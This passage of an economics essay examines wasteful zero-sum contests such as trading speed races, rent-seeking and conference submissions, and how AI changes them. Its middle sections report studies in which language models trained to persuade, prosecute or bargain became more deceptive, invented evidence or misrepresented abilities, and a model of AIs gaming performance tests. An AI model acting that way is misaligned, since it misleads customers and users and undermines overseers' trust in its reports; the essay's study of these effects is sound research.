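A sniping program that buys an outdated offer does exactly what its owner wants. It deceives nobody and follows the exchange's rules. Alignment researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user wants. The programs in the speed race meet that standard, yet the race still costs investors money and uses up resources.

Intent alignment makes an AI pursue its user's goal, and in any contest that goal is to win. Each AI therefore works to beat the others, and much of their effort cancels out. Even if every AI serves its user perfectly, together they can waste resources worth most of the prize.

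Better alignment may not even benefit the contestants as a group, though each has a strong reason to want it. Suppose two equal rivals each spend $25 million competing for $100 million, as in the earlier example, and each rival's AI spends half its time on something its owner didn't ask for. If one firm corrects the fault, each dollar it spends buys twice as much effort. It then wins two times out of three, and its expected profit rises from $25 million to about $44 million. But if both firms correct it, each again spends $25 million and wins half the time, so its expected profit is still $25 million.

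Experiments with groups of AI agents support a similar conclusion less directly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less well, partly because agents working on narrow parts of a task overlooked the guidelines. The agents in this study were working together rather than competing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several studies of this kind and acknowledges that none showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The speed race is better evidence on this point because it would happen even if no program made a mistake.

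### What the argument does not show

Intent alignment still matters a great deal. Much of what people ask of AI isn't a contest, and an AI that ignores its user can do damage in any setting. Remedies for wasteful contests also depend on intent alignment. For example, a judge's limit of 50 document requests per side works only if the lawyers' AIs respect it.

The waste in trading is also far less serious than a loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or switch off AI systems. Sniping in shares costs about $5 billion a year, and exchanges could end most of it by changing their rules. If people lost control of a much more capable system, they might not be able to regain it.

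AI safety researchers have debated on an online forum whether algorithmic trading is a central example of AI risk. One participant predicted that algorithmic trading would not lead to AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution. They thought a trading system could reshape the world only if it became superintelligent while its makers badly misjudged it, and that both were unlikely. Another replied that if a trading company led the field in AI, research that ignored safety might look profitable right up until a catastrophe.

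The first participant is probably right that trading is an unlikely route to such a catastrophe. But the speed race is an example of a different problem, in which owners keep full control of their systems and still harm other people. The reply is right that in both problems, a firm's profits don't reflect the harm it does to others.

### When training to win changes the AI

Competition can also make the AI itself behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

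For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played twenty simulated people with different life stories, who said which message they preferred and why. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the more popular message. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience would say about both messages. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for deception and other harms. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

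| Task | Reported gain | Reported harm | Share of messages with that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% before, 2.60% after |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% before, 6.97% after |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% before, 4.79% after |

The gains are smaller than they sound. "6.3% more sales" means the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons. In the first two rows, the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3% in sales had only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

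The sales result is very weak evidence of growing deception. The 14% increase amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, and it came entirely from one of three checks by GPT-4o. The other two checks each flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

The social media result is much stronger. Both figures come from the same run. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. But the same training method reduced Llama's disinformation on social media by 28.9%.

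Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar characteristics instead of life stories. Deceptive marketing and populist language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. The 188.6% increase shrank to 77.4%.

In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. But the test didn't measure whether the pitches were true. One pitch included a made-up claim that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review, which might make the lie unprofitable.

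This is a different problem from the speed race, in which programs waste resources without becoming less obedient. In El and Zou's experiment, some models became more likely to break their instructions to be truthful. A seller who wanted an honest pitch would no longer have an AI that did what they wanted, but one who cared only about sales might be satisfied, and the customers would be harmed.

The experiment also involved less competition than its title suggests, because both messages came from the same model during training. The results show what happens when developers reward a model for winning approval. Competition gives companies a reason to train their models this way.

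### Similar results in persuasion and bargaining

Nobody appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment directly, but other researchers have found that training a model to persuade can make it less honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor earned a reward for raising the probability of a conviction as estimated by another model playing a juror.

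Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than in El and Zou's experiment. When the juror was hard to persuade, the models went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. Sound logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented claims. Some of the invented claims seem to have been errors, because the models often failed to recognise them as false when asked.

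Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct. Training the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest.

Bargaining is partly a contest, but a sale can also leave both sides better off. If a buyer values a bag of rice at $2 and the seller values it at $1, a sale makes them $1 better off between them, and they compete over how to divide that dollar. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit in such negotiations. The model got better deals but became less honest. When the buyer and seller were trained together, their combined gains were lower than those of untrained agents. Every completed sale in the experiment captured the full gain, so the trained agents must have failed to agree more often.

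However, deception doesn't always help agents win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for contracts deceived more when they had explicit permission, but did not win more often. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), once they could revise their own instructions, they learned to misrepresent their abilities in ways that won more contracts.

### Can prices discipline a disobedient AI?

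Market pressure can also restrain an AI's misbehaviour. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's AI divides its computing capacity between useful work and a task its owner doesn't want. For example, a programming AI might work on passing its performance tests without solving the problem they were meant to check. The AI values both the firm's profit and its own test score. The owner knows this but can't control how the AI divides its capacity.

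When AIs spend less time on useful work, firms want fewer employees. The number of workers in the model is fixed, so wages fall. Lower wages make an extra hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives each AI a reason to return to useful work.

A shared risk works in the opposite direction. Pinter assumes that the more capacity AIs divert, the more likely a common disaster is to destroy part of the economy's output. The disaster would reduce profits but not test scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the AIs. In one example, the same economy can settle with AIs diverting either about 3% of their capacity, with a roughly 14% chance of disaster under Pinter's formula, or about 87%, with a roughly 99% chance.

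Pinter chose those numbers to show that both outcomes are possible, not to predict either. When Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. That is weak evidence, because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

Pinter's model also shows why firms may buy too much AI capacity. Each firm counts its own profits but not the risk its AI adds for everyone else, much as a trading firm ignores the harm its faster equipment does to rivals. But in the model, that risk comes entirely from AIs that divert resources from their owners' goals. If the AIs pursued only their owners' profits, the disaster would never happen. The same change would not end the speed race, because trading programs already pursue their owners' profits.

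### Market rules as a layer of alignment

If obedient AIs can produce a harmful race, people may need to change the rules under which the AIs compete. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that alignment depends on the market as well as on the AI. An exchange's rules determine which orders can trade, which have priority and what happens to the rest. An AI that maximises profit will race for speed in a limit order book, but in a batch auction it has more reason to compete on price.

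Inverso and his co-authors want to describe these rules in a mathematical language based on chemical reactions. A buy order and a sell order "react" to produce a trade, a better-priced order blocks a worse-priced one, and unmatched orders remain for later. Researchers could then prove, for instance, that an exchange always follows its own priority rules.

Such a proof would not prevent sniping. An exchange could follow its priority rule perfectly and still reward the first trader to reach an outdated offer. Inverso and colleagues acknowledge that sniping is a strategic response to the rules, which is harder to analyse than whether the exchange follows the rules. Predicting sniping also requires an economic model of what traders gain, such as Budish and his co-authors' model.

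Their position paper contains no experiments, but Taiwan's stock exchange provides some evidence for the paper's main claim. When the exchange replaced auctions with continuous trading, liquidity providers lost more to better-informed traders, although we have no reason to think traders' goals had changed.

### Which approach addresses which problem?

These arguments support different priorities. The table compares how four approaches would affect the speed race and the kind of deceptive selling that El and Zou studied.

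| Approach | Speed race | Deceptive selling |
|---|---|---|
| Make each AI do what its user wants | Continues | Falls if the user wants honesty |
| Forbid harmful methods, such as deception | Continues | Falls if the AI obeys |
| Make AIs cooperate | May cost firms less, but investors may still pay as much | Falls only if sellers' AIs consider customers |
| Change the rules of the contest | Can end | Falls if honesty becomes more profitable |

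*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, illustrates the second approach. Hall worried that a trading AI could learn that market turmoil brings large profits, and then make a shock worse. He suggested training such systems to follow the regulators' rule book, and testing whether they value compliance itself or merely avoid getting caught. This could prevent some serious harm, but an AI that followed the rules perfectly could still join the speed race, because reacting first to public news is allowed.

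Supporters of the third approach argue that researchers should study how AIs behave together. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that an AI can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in collective harm. Cooperation can help even when only some participants have learned it. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), competing firms can cut prices so far that the market collapses. Training one firm to keep prices stable also helped competitors without that training.

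But contestants can also cooperate at other people's expense. A truce among snipers would not help investors, and trading programs that learn to collude make investors pay more. Cooperation benefits society only if the contestants also consider the people who supply the prize.

Well-designed rules can make honesty profitable. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), combining seller reputations with warranties nearly eliminated deception by AI sellers that faced higher fees or financial distress. The combination worked less well during a price war, when thin profit margins reduced honest sellers' advantage.

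Competition can protect users if they choose the winner. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who consults several misaligned AIs can do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned AI. One condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals matches the user's. Suppose a patient must choose between two drugs, and each manufacturer's AI cares about the patient's health but also wants to sell its own drug. If the two biases are equally strong, they cancel out in the average. The patient benefits because the AIs have to compete for her trust, but a liquidity provider can't choose which sniper it trades with.

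Changing the rules is therefore the most promising of the four approaches for a race between obedient AIs. Exchanges and regulators can also change trading rules without waiting for progress in alignment research. That doesn't make rule changes a higher priority than aligning individual systems, because losing control of those systems could do much more harm.

### Does refusing contest work only move it to a rival?

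An AI developer could refuse to let customers use its systems for wasteful contests, but the customers might go elsewhere. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they still ran the task on models that anyone can download. OpenAI had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

For wasted spending, the objection holds even if the substitute is worse. If both rivals in the earlier example lost access to the best AI and switched to one that was half as good, each would still spend $25 million. Refusing reduces waste only if it keeps someone out of the contest or makes the result depend less on effort. Refusing is more useful against deception, because a less persuasive substitute should mislead fewer people.

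A contestant can do more by holding back, provided that nobody else can enter. If one of the two rivals commits to spending $16 million instead of $25 million, the other does best by spending $24 million, and total spending falls from $50 million to $40 million. The restrained firm's expected profit falls by only $1 million, while its rival's rises by $11 million. But in the speed race, free entry would let another firm take the restrained firm's place.

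In the race among AI companies to build artificial general intelligence, the main danger is catastrophe rather than wasted spending. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn assume that arriving first is very valuable and that unsafe development could be disastrous for everyone, including the companies that lose. In their model, a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can reduce the total danger, because its rivals have less need to hurry and so may slow down too (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the same model, giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but it may also make development safer when there are few companies. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide how capable their systems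 are.

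## Do zero-sum contests draw talent and computing power from better uses?

When a trading firm hires a gifted engineer, society loses the work she would have done elsewhere. Suppose a manufacturer would pay her $200,000 a year, which is what her work is worth to it, and other companies would gain another $300,000 a year by learning from her ideas. A trading firm offers her $400,000 a year to help it win races. If her wins only move money between firms, she earns $200,000 more each year by taking the job, but society loses $500,000 worth of useful work.

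### Why able people may choose contests

Baumol (1990) argued in *Entrepreneurship* that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that the "rules of the game" strongly influence whether they create wealth or compete for existing wealth. In ancient Rome, people of standing could respectably make money from land, loans and public office, and they left industry and commerce largely to former slaves. The statesman Cicero, who had a reputation for honesty, made 2.2 million sesterces from his term as a provincial governor, more than three times what he considered a luxurious annual income.

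Baumol thought these rewards helped explain why the Romans never put some of their inventions into wide use, though he did not regard such history as conclusive. *Testing Baumol* later reported support for the theory that good institutions draw entrepreneurs away from lobbying and lawsuits.

Baumol credited the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny with reaching the same hypothesis independently. In their 1991 model, people choose the occupation that pays most for their ability. Rent-seeking can pay very well because existing wealth is often much larger than the market for a new product. It is also easy to see who won a lawsuit or made a profitable trade, while an inventor on a large company's team may get little credit.

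In the model, everyone else copies the best entrepreneur's technology, so that entrepreneur's ability determines how fast technology improves. If the most able people become rent-seekers instead, the economy grows more slowly year after year.

Murphy and his co-authors looked for this effect in 91 countries by comparing economic growth from 1970 to 1985 with what college students were studying in 1970. Countries where the share of students in engineering was ten percentage points higher grew about half a percentage point a year faster. Countries where the share in law was ten points higher grew 0.3 points a year slower, but that result was not statistically significant.

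The links between economic growth and the study of engineering and law are weak evidence of cause and effect. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to primary school. Once the researchers took such differences into account, neither subject had a clear link with growth across the 91 countries, although the negative link with law was stronger in the 55 countries with at least 10,000 college students. Students may also choose engineering because they expect industry to grow. And the number of law students doesn't show how many lawyers will do wasteful work.

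### When expertise itself is an arms race

Hiring experts can leave society worse off even when they never use their expertise. Glode, Green and Lowery (2012), in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*, modelled firms that trade directly with each other, as they do in many bond and derivatives markets. In the model, a firm hires experts to judge what a security is worth when another firm makes it an offer.

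For example, a buyer makes a single offer for a security that is worth $10 more to her than to the seller. Its value to the seller is equally likely to be $98 or $102. If neither of them knows which, she offers $100 and he accepts. If he has an expert who knows, he will turn down $100 when the value is $102, so she does better to offer $102, which he will always accept. The expert has earned him $2 without affecting whether they trade.

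If the market becomes more volatile, so that the value is either $90 or $110, the buyer gains nothing by making an offer that an expert seller would always accept. She offers $90 instead, and they trade only half the time.

| Possible values to the seller | Does the seller have an expert? | Buyer's best offer | Chance of a trade | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
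| $98 or $102 | No | $100 | 100% | $10 | $0 |
| $98 or $102 | Yes | $102 | 100% | $8 | $2 |
| $90 or $110 | No | $100 | 100% | $10 | $0 |
| $90 or $110 | Yes | $90 | 50% | $5 | $0 |

In the calm market, if two firms take turns making offers and both have experts, each gains $2 when it sells and loses $2 when it buys. The gains and losses cancel, so each firm is left worse off by its experts' salaries. But a firm that dismissed its experts would still lose $2 as a buyer and would no longer gain $2 as a seller. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with a danger that the speed race in the earlier model does not have: when volatility jumps, the experts' knowledge prevents trades that would have made both sides better off.

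Glode and his co-authors think this helps explain why financial firms suddenly stopped trading with each other in the 2008 crisis. To isolate the incentive to overspend on expertise, they assumed that it has no other use, but they acknowledge that real financial experts do useful work.

### Has finance taken more of the talent?

Philippon and Reshef (2012) found in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* that American finance workers earned about the same as other workers with similar education until 1990. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more. Finance jobs were highly skilled and well paid before 1940 and after 1985, but less so in between. These changes coincided with changes in regulation, as Baumol's theory would suggest.

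Part of the extra pay makes up for risk. Philippon and Reshef found that changes in earnings risk could explain about half of the increase in finance's average pay premium. Their earlier working paper, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), estimated that rents accounted for 30% to 50% of the recent pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector.

Higher pay does not necessarily attract more able people. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, measured talent in Sweden using men's scores on military aptitude tests and women's school grades. Finance workers were more able than average, but their advantage did not grow between 1990 and 2017, even as their relative pay rose sharply. Relative pay rose even for secretaries and doorkeepers in finance. Up to half of the industry's increase in relative pay came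 from firms sharing their growing profits with employees.

Marin and Vona (2023), in *Finance and the reallocation of scientific, engineering and mathematical talent*, found that US graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics shifted towards finance between 1980 and 2019, and faster in the last decade. They also cite a study of top French engineering schools, where the share of graduates working in finance rose from 2% in 1986 to 8% in 2011.

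These findings are compatible with the Swedish ones. If a bank hires a physicist instead of an equally able economist, the average ability of its staff stays the same, but society may lose the physicist's research. Marin and Vona could not tell whether the new recruits made finance more productive or helped it capture more rent.

### Would they have become inventors?

Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, studied this question using records of Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduates. Among science and engineering graduates, a one-standard-deviation increase in grades was associated with 40% more patents later in life and a 44% lower chance of taking a first job in finance. Top performers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, were also less likely to work in finance and more likely to do research.

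Finance was therefore not taking the students best prepared to invent, but it was still taking many able ones. Nearly a quarter of mathematics majors went straight into finance, compared with about 9% of all science and engineering majors. Patents also don't measure everything society loses, because a mathematician who proves an important theorem usually doesn't patent anything.

The 2008 crisis is a rough test of what students do when jobs in finance disappear. Between 3% and 4% of students who were in their first year at the time seem to have chosen science or engineering over management or economics because of the crisis. These students had entered with below-average academic records. In Murphy and his co-authors' model, too, the least able rent-seekers leave first when rents fall. But some students may have switched because the crisis also made jobs outside finance harder to find.

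### How much is each profession worth to everyone else?

To estimate what society loses when someone changes profession, we need to know how much each profession benefits or harms people who don't pay for its services. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, drew on existing research and concluded that high-paying professions tend to harm others, while lower-paying ones tend to benefit them. The table shows estimates from their 2015 draft, which used American incomes in 2005.

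| Profession | Effect on others, as a share of all income | Effect per dollar of the profession's income | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | +16.7% | +$9.28 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research makes possible |
| Teaching | +7.3% | +$2.28 | Pupils' higher earnings, minus teachers' pay |
| Engineering | +0.6% | +$0.15 | Murphy and his co-authors' comparison of countries |
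| Law | −0.2% | −$0.10 | The same comparison |
| Finance | −1.4% | −$0.33 | The extra fees investors pay for funds that try to beat the market |

Lockwood and his co-authors call these figures "highly uncertain extrapolations". The figures for law and engineering come from the weak evidence described above. The figure for research depends on the value of medical advances, and another method gives 2.7% of income instead of 16.7%. The lower figure would still be about $1.50 per dollar of researchers' income.

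The estimate for finance counts all the extra fees as waste, on the grounds that share and bond prices predict companies' earnings no better than they did in 1960. The total is about $88 billion a year, far more than the $5 billion at stake in speed races. It mainly reflects competition between fund managers, so it doesn't measure the harm an additional employee at a high-speed trading firm would do.

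In *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours converted a later version of these estimates into dollars per job. It put the harm from an average finance job at $104,000 a year and the benefit from an average research job at about $950,000. But it thinks such estimates are more likely to be too large than too small, because one more worker in an established industry usually has less effect than the average worker. A newcomer also lowers wages slightly, which leads some other people to leave or stay out, so the industry grows by less than one person.

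### Trading firms and AI laboratories want the same people

Shu suggested that finance had attracted few of the best future inventors because inventing requires deep knowledge of one subject, while finance valued a mix of analytical and social skills. Trading firms now recruit people with deep knowledge of machine learning, so Shu's reassuring result may no longer apply to those firms.

New PhDs in machine learning can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at a trading firm, and some earn $800,000, according to recruiters' estimates in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (October 2026). AI companies compete by offering more public recognition and shares that may rise in value.

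People have moved in both directions between trading firms and AI labs. Several employees of Hudson River Trading have gone to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. Former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities.

Banks are recruiting from the same group. JPMorgan has hired Xi Chen, a professor at New York University, to lead a new AI Markets Lab. The team is looking for people with full-time experience in high-frequency trading or extensive experience in pre-training, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. *JPMorgan is hiring high-frequency traders for a new 'AI Markets Lab'* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Jane Street and Citadel Securities each paid over $2 million per employee in 2025.

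Trading firms also pay to train researchers. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. G-Research supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities and has funded 36 researchers through a European network. Capital Fund Management, a Paris firm, has set up a machine-learning laboratory where scientists can do long-term academic research without having to produce trading signals right away.

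This funding offsets the loss of researchers to other employers only to the extent that it pays for doctorates that would not otherwise have happened. If a firm funds ten such doctorates and hires four of the graduates, other employers have six more researchers available to them. If universities would have funded the same ten students anyway, other employers have four fewer. Hedgeweek does not report how many of the students would have been funded anyway.

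### What does this do to AI safety research?

Hedgeweek does not say in its account how many researchers have changed employers or whether any of them worked on AI safety, so the account can't show whether trading firms have slowed safety research. High pay in trading could draw people away from the field or make them more expensive to keep, but staff who leave trading firms for AI companies may also become safety researchers.

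Traders can also donate to the fields they might otherwise have worked in. 80,000 Hours argues that most people in ordinary jobs can do more good through donations than through their work. Someone who earns $600,000 a year at a trading firm and donates a quarter of it to safety research contributes $150,000 annually. That could more than make up for their absence if the field is short of money, but not if it has enough money and too few qualified people.

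The loss to society also depends on which job the person would otherwise have taken. A trading firm might hire a researcher away from a university safety group, or from a team racing to build a more powerful AI model. The second move might even reduce the danger from AI, if nobody equally good takes over the job.

### When AI does the contest work

If AI takes over the work of competing, it could free people for more useful work without reducing what the contest costs. In the example of two equal rivals competing for $100 million, each spends $25 million, enough to employ 50 researchers at $500,000 each. If computers later do all their work, each rival in Tullock's model will still spend $25 million, but on chips and electricity, and the 100 researchers can do something else.

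When a trading firm replaces researchers with chips, society gains if the researchers' new work benefits others more than the chips would have elsewhere. If the researchers join another zero-sum contest, society may gain nothing. The supply of chips can grow more easily than the supply of exceptional researchers. While chips are scarce, a trading firm's order leaves fewer for hospitals, universities and AI companies, or raises the price they pay. Once manufacturers expand production, the order takes fewer chips from others, but it still uses labour, materials and electricity to make and run the additional chips.

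So far, trading firms are both buying more chips and competing harder for researchers. Jane Street's contract with Crusoe costs $2.6 billion a year, enough to pay 4,000 new machine-learning PhDs $650,000 each. Computing power is therefore already a very large part of the resources that the contest between trading firms can draw in.

It is harder to tell how much of this computing power would otherwise have gone to AI laboratories. The number of GPUs a firm owns is a poor guide to its computing power, because a new chip can do far more work than an old one and some firms rent their chips. An AI laboratory might use the chips either to train a more dangerous model or to test whether an existing one is safe.

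## What could limit the waste outside financial markets?

A stock exchange can end most sniping by changing how one computer handles orders. Courts, employers and research funders have no single system that they could change to the same effect, but whoever runs a contest can still change the size of the prize, the cost of effort, the number of entries or how strongly effort affects the result.

### Taxing the prize

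In the earlier example, two equal rivals each spend $25 million competing for $100 million. If the government takes 40% of the prize from the winner, they are competing for $60 million, and each spends $15 million. Total spending falls from $50 million to $30 million, and the government has $40 million to use elsewhere.

An ordinary tax on profits wouldn't do this, because firms can deduct their costs. A 40% profit tax takes 40 cents from each extra dollar of expected winnings, but it also lowers a firm's tax bill by 40 cents for each dollar it spends trying to win. As long as the loser has other income to deduct its costs from, both rivals still spend $25 million.

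The government also has to know which income comes from a contest. In *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, Rothschild and Scheuer (2016) study how it should tax people when it sees only their total income. A lawyer may spend the morning on a useful contract and the afternoon on a dispute over documents, and a special tax on lawyers would tax both kinds of work.

Rothschild and Scheuer show that a tax on all income to limit rent-seeking should usually not be set at the average rate of harm, because the tax changes which activity pays better. If a fifth of all income comes from rent-seeking, and half of each such dollar is at other people's expense, the average rate of harm is 10%.

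For example, imagine that engineers earn $50 an hour and work a total of 18 million hours a year. Other people spend 2 million hours a year competing for a fixed $100 million, so they also earn $50 an hour on average. A new income tax leads everybody to work 10% less. Engineers still earn $50 an hour before tax, but the contestants now share the same $100 million over 1.8 million hours, or about $56 an hour. Engineers switch to the contest until it takes up 2 million hours again and pays $50 an hour. The tax has reduced engineering from 18 million hours to 16 million and has not reduced the contest.

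In the extreme case where people switch freely between productive work and rent-seeking, and rent-seekers take money only from each other, the best corrective tax on income is zero, even though the contest is pure waste. Rent-seekers may instead mainly harm productive workers, for instance by claiming credit for their ideas. Discouraging rent-seeking then makes productive work pay better, so the best tax is higher than the obvious one.

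In Rothschild and Scheuer's model, fitted to American incomes, these shifts between activities could matter as much as the original harm. In the 2011 version of the paper, they found that fairly modest top tax rates can be best even if every top earner is a rent-seeker, because the top earners' efforts discourage others from joining them by leaving less to gain. A government would therefore need to know who loses from rent-seeking as well as how much they lose, and nobody has good figures for either.

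### Charging for effort

In Tullock's model, a tax on effort can halve the waste without making either rival worse off. If the two rivals must pay a dollar in tax for every dollar they spend on competing, each still pays out $25 million in total, but half of that goes to the government. The contest then uses up $25 million worth of labour and equipment instead of $50 million. It is difficult, however, to tax only the wasteful effort.

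A financial transaction tax, which takes a small percentage of every trade, shows how a remedy can cost people more than the problem it addresses. In the London races, the winner gained about 2 basis points on average, so a tax of 10 basis points (0.1%) would make most sniping unprofitable. But the races cost other traders only about half a basis point per trade, so the tax would cost them roughly 19 times as much. It would also stop some useful trades. The retiree who would gain 3 cents by selling a $50 share would owe 5 cents in tax, so she would keep it.

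Traders can also avoid a tax by trading abroad. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991 and doubled the rate in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf found that about 60% of trading in the most active Swedish shares then moved to London. Britain taxes share purchases at 0.5% but exempts recognised intermediaries, including many trading firms, so the tax doesn't discourage those firms from racing. The races that Aquilina and his co-authors measured took place while that tax was in force. The tax on speed equipment that Biais and his co-authors proposed would target the race more directly, provided that officials can tell such equipment from ordinary computers.

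A fee can discourage people from sending things that AI has made almost free to produce. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect online platforms to charge for posts or listings, partly because recipients can learn something about a sender from their willingness to pay. They give the working example of "pay-per-crawl", a feature from Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites. It lets a website charge AI agents for visiting, so the agents' owners pay for some of the load the agents create.

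A flat court filing fee would block small, valid claims along with the lawsuits it is meant to deter. In the earlier example of a $40,000 claim that AI made worth bringing, the claimant expects to gain $9,000 after costs, so a $9,500 fee would stop the lawsuit. It would also keep the housekeeper from suing the employers who owe her $3,000. Refunding the fee to claimants who win would help, because people with strong claims would expect to get it back, but she would still need $9,500 before she could sue.

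### Limiting the number of entries

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has since made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000. STOC's committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing.

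The committee therefore tried several new rules. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the papers are public. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

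The video restores a difference in effort that AI had removed. Someone who understands a proof can record a talk about it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't must first learn the material. AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk.

STOC's public list nevertheless showed 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Some of these papers may have dropped out on 16 November, when the videos were due. The rules may also have kept the total from rising further, but there was no comparable STOC without them to test this.

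The cap limits how many papers each person can submit but not how many people submit. Four hundred people writing alone could submit 2,000 papers without breaking the rule, and AI lets in people who could not have written a paper before. Even if only one committee member read each paper, the 99 members would have about eight papers each with 800 submissions and about 17 each with 1,665. STOC also lets reviewers use AI, which reduces the work of judging papers. Making the papers public helps because a reviewer can then give one to an AI system without revealing anything confidential.

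The rules can also harm honest authors. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the cap could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers. An adviser with eight students can co-author only five of their submissions. Fortnow also worries that reviewers who judge the videos will favour native English speakers. STOC lets authors request exceptions, which should help in some of these cases.

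Fortnow would prefer conferences to focus on bringing researchers together and to stop celebrating papers for complicated proofs. That would reduce the reward for getting such a paper accepted, and might discourage more submissions than a cap would. But employers would still need a way to choose among researchers, so researchers could end up competing on whatever employers looked at instead.

STOC is only partly a zero-sum contest. It has limited room for talks, but a correct proof is useful even if the committee rejects it. The main waste is reviewers' time and papers that nobody needed, so a cap that kept good papers from being written would do more harm than good.

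### Drawing lots

Choosing the winner partly at random makes the outcome of a contest depend less on effort. If a coin toss settles the contest between the two rivals half the time, their efforts matter only in the other half. They compete as if the prize were $50 million, and their total spending falls from $50 million to $25 million.

Research funders that use lotteries usually draw only from applications that meet a set standard. A funder with 20 grants might judge 40 of its 100 applications good enough. Each of the 40 would then have an even chance of a grant, so applicants would gain nothing from polishing a proposal that already met the standard. The funder couldn't pick the best 20, but it would lose little if its reviewers can't reliably tell which those are.

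The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards its Explorer Grants this way. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in 2020 and found that 63% thought a lottery acceptable for these grants, but most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. That result doesn't support the theory, though it relies on applicants' own accounts of their time.

One possible reason is that applicants still have to meet the standard. In the example, an application that moves from just below the standard to just above it gains a 50% chance of $100,000. Applicants who don't know exactly where the standard is set may keep polishing to be safe. If AI gets all 100 applications above it, each has a one-in-five chance, and the funder is picking at random from the whole pool.

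Lotteries also need to limit how many applications each person can submit. Otherwise applicants could have AI write hundreds, much as traders on Arbitrum sent hundreds of copies of one transaction. Such a limit works only if the funder knows who is applying. Shahidi and his co-authors expect false identities to become harder to detect as AI agents act for more people online, and they discuss digital identity cards and iris scans as possible remedies. STOC avoids most of this problem by requiring named authors.

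### Could AI agents negotiate a truce?

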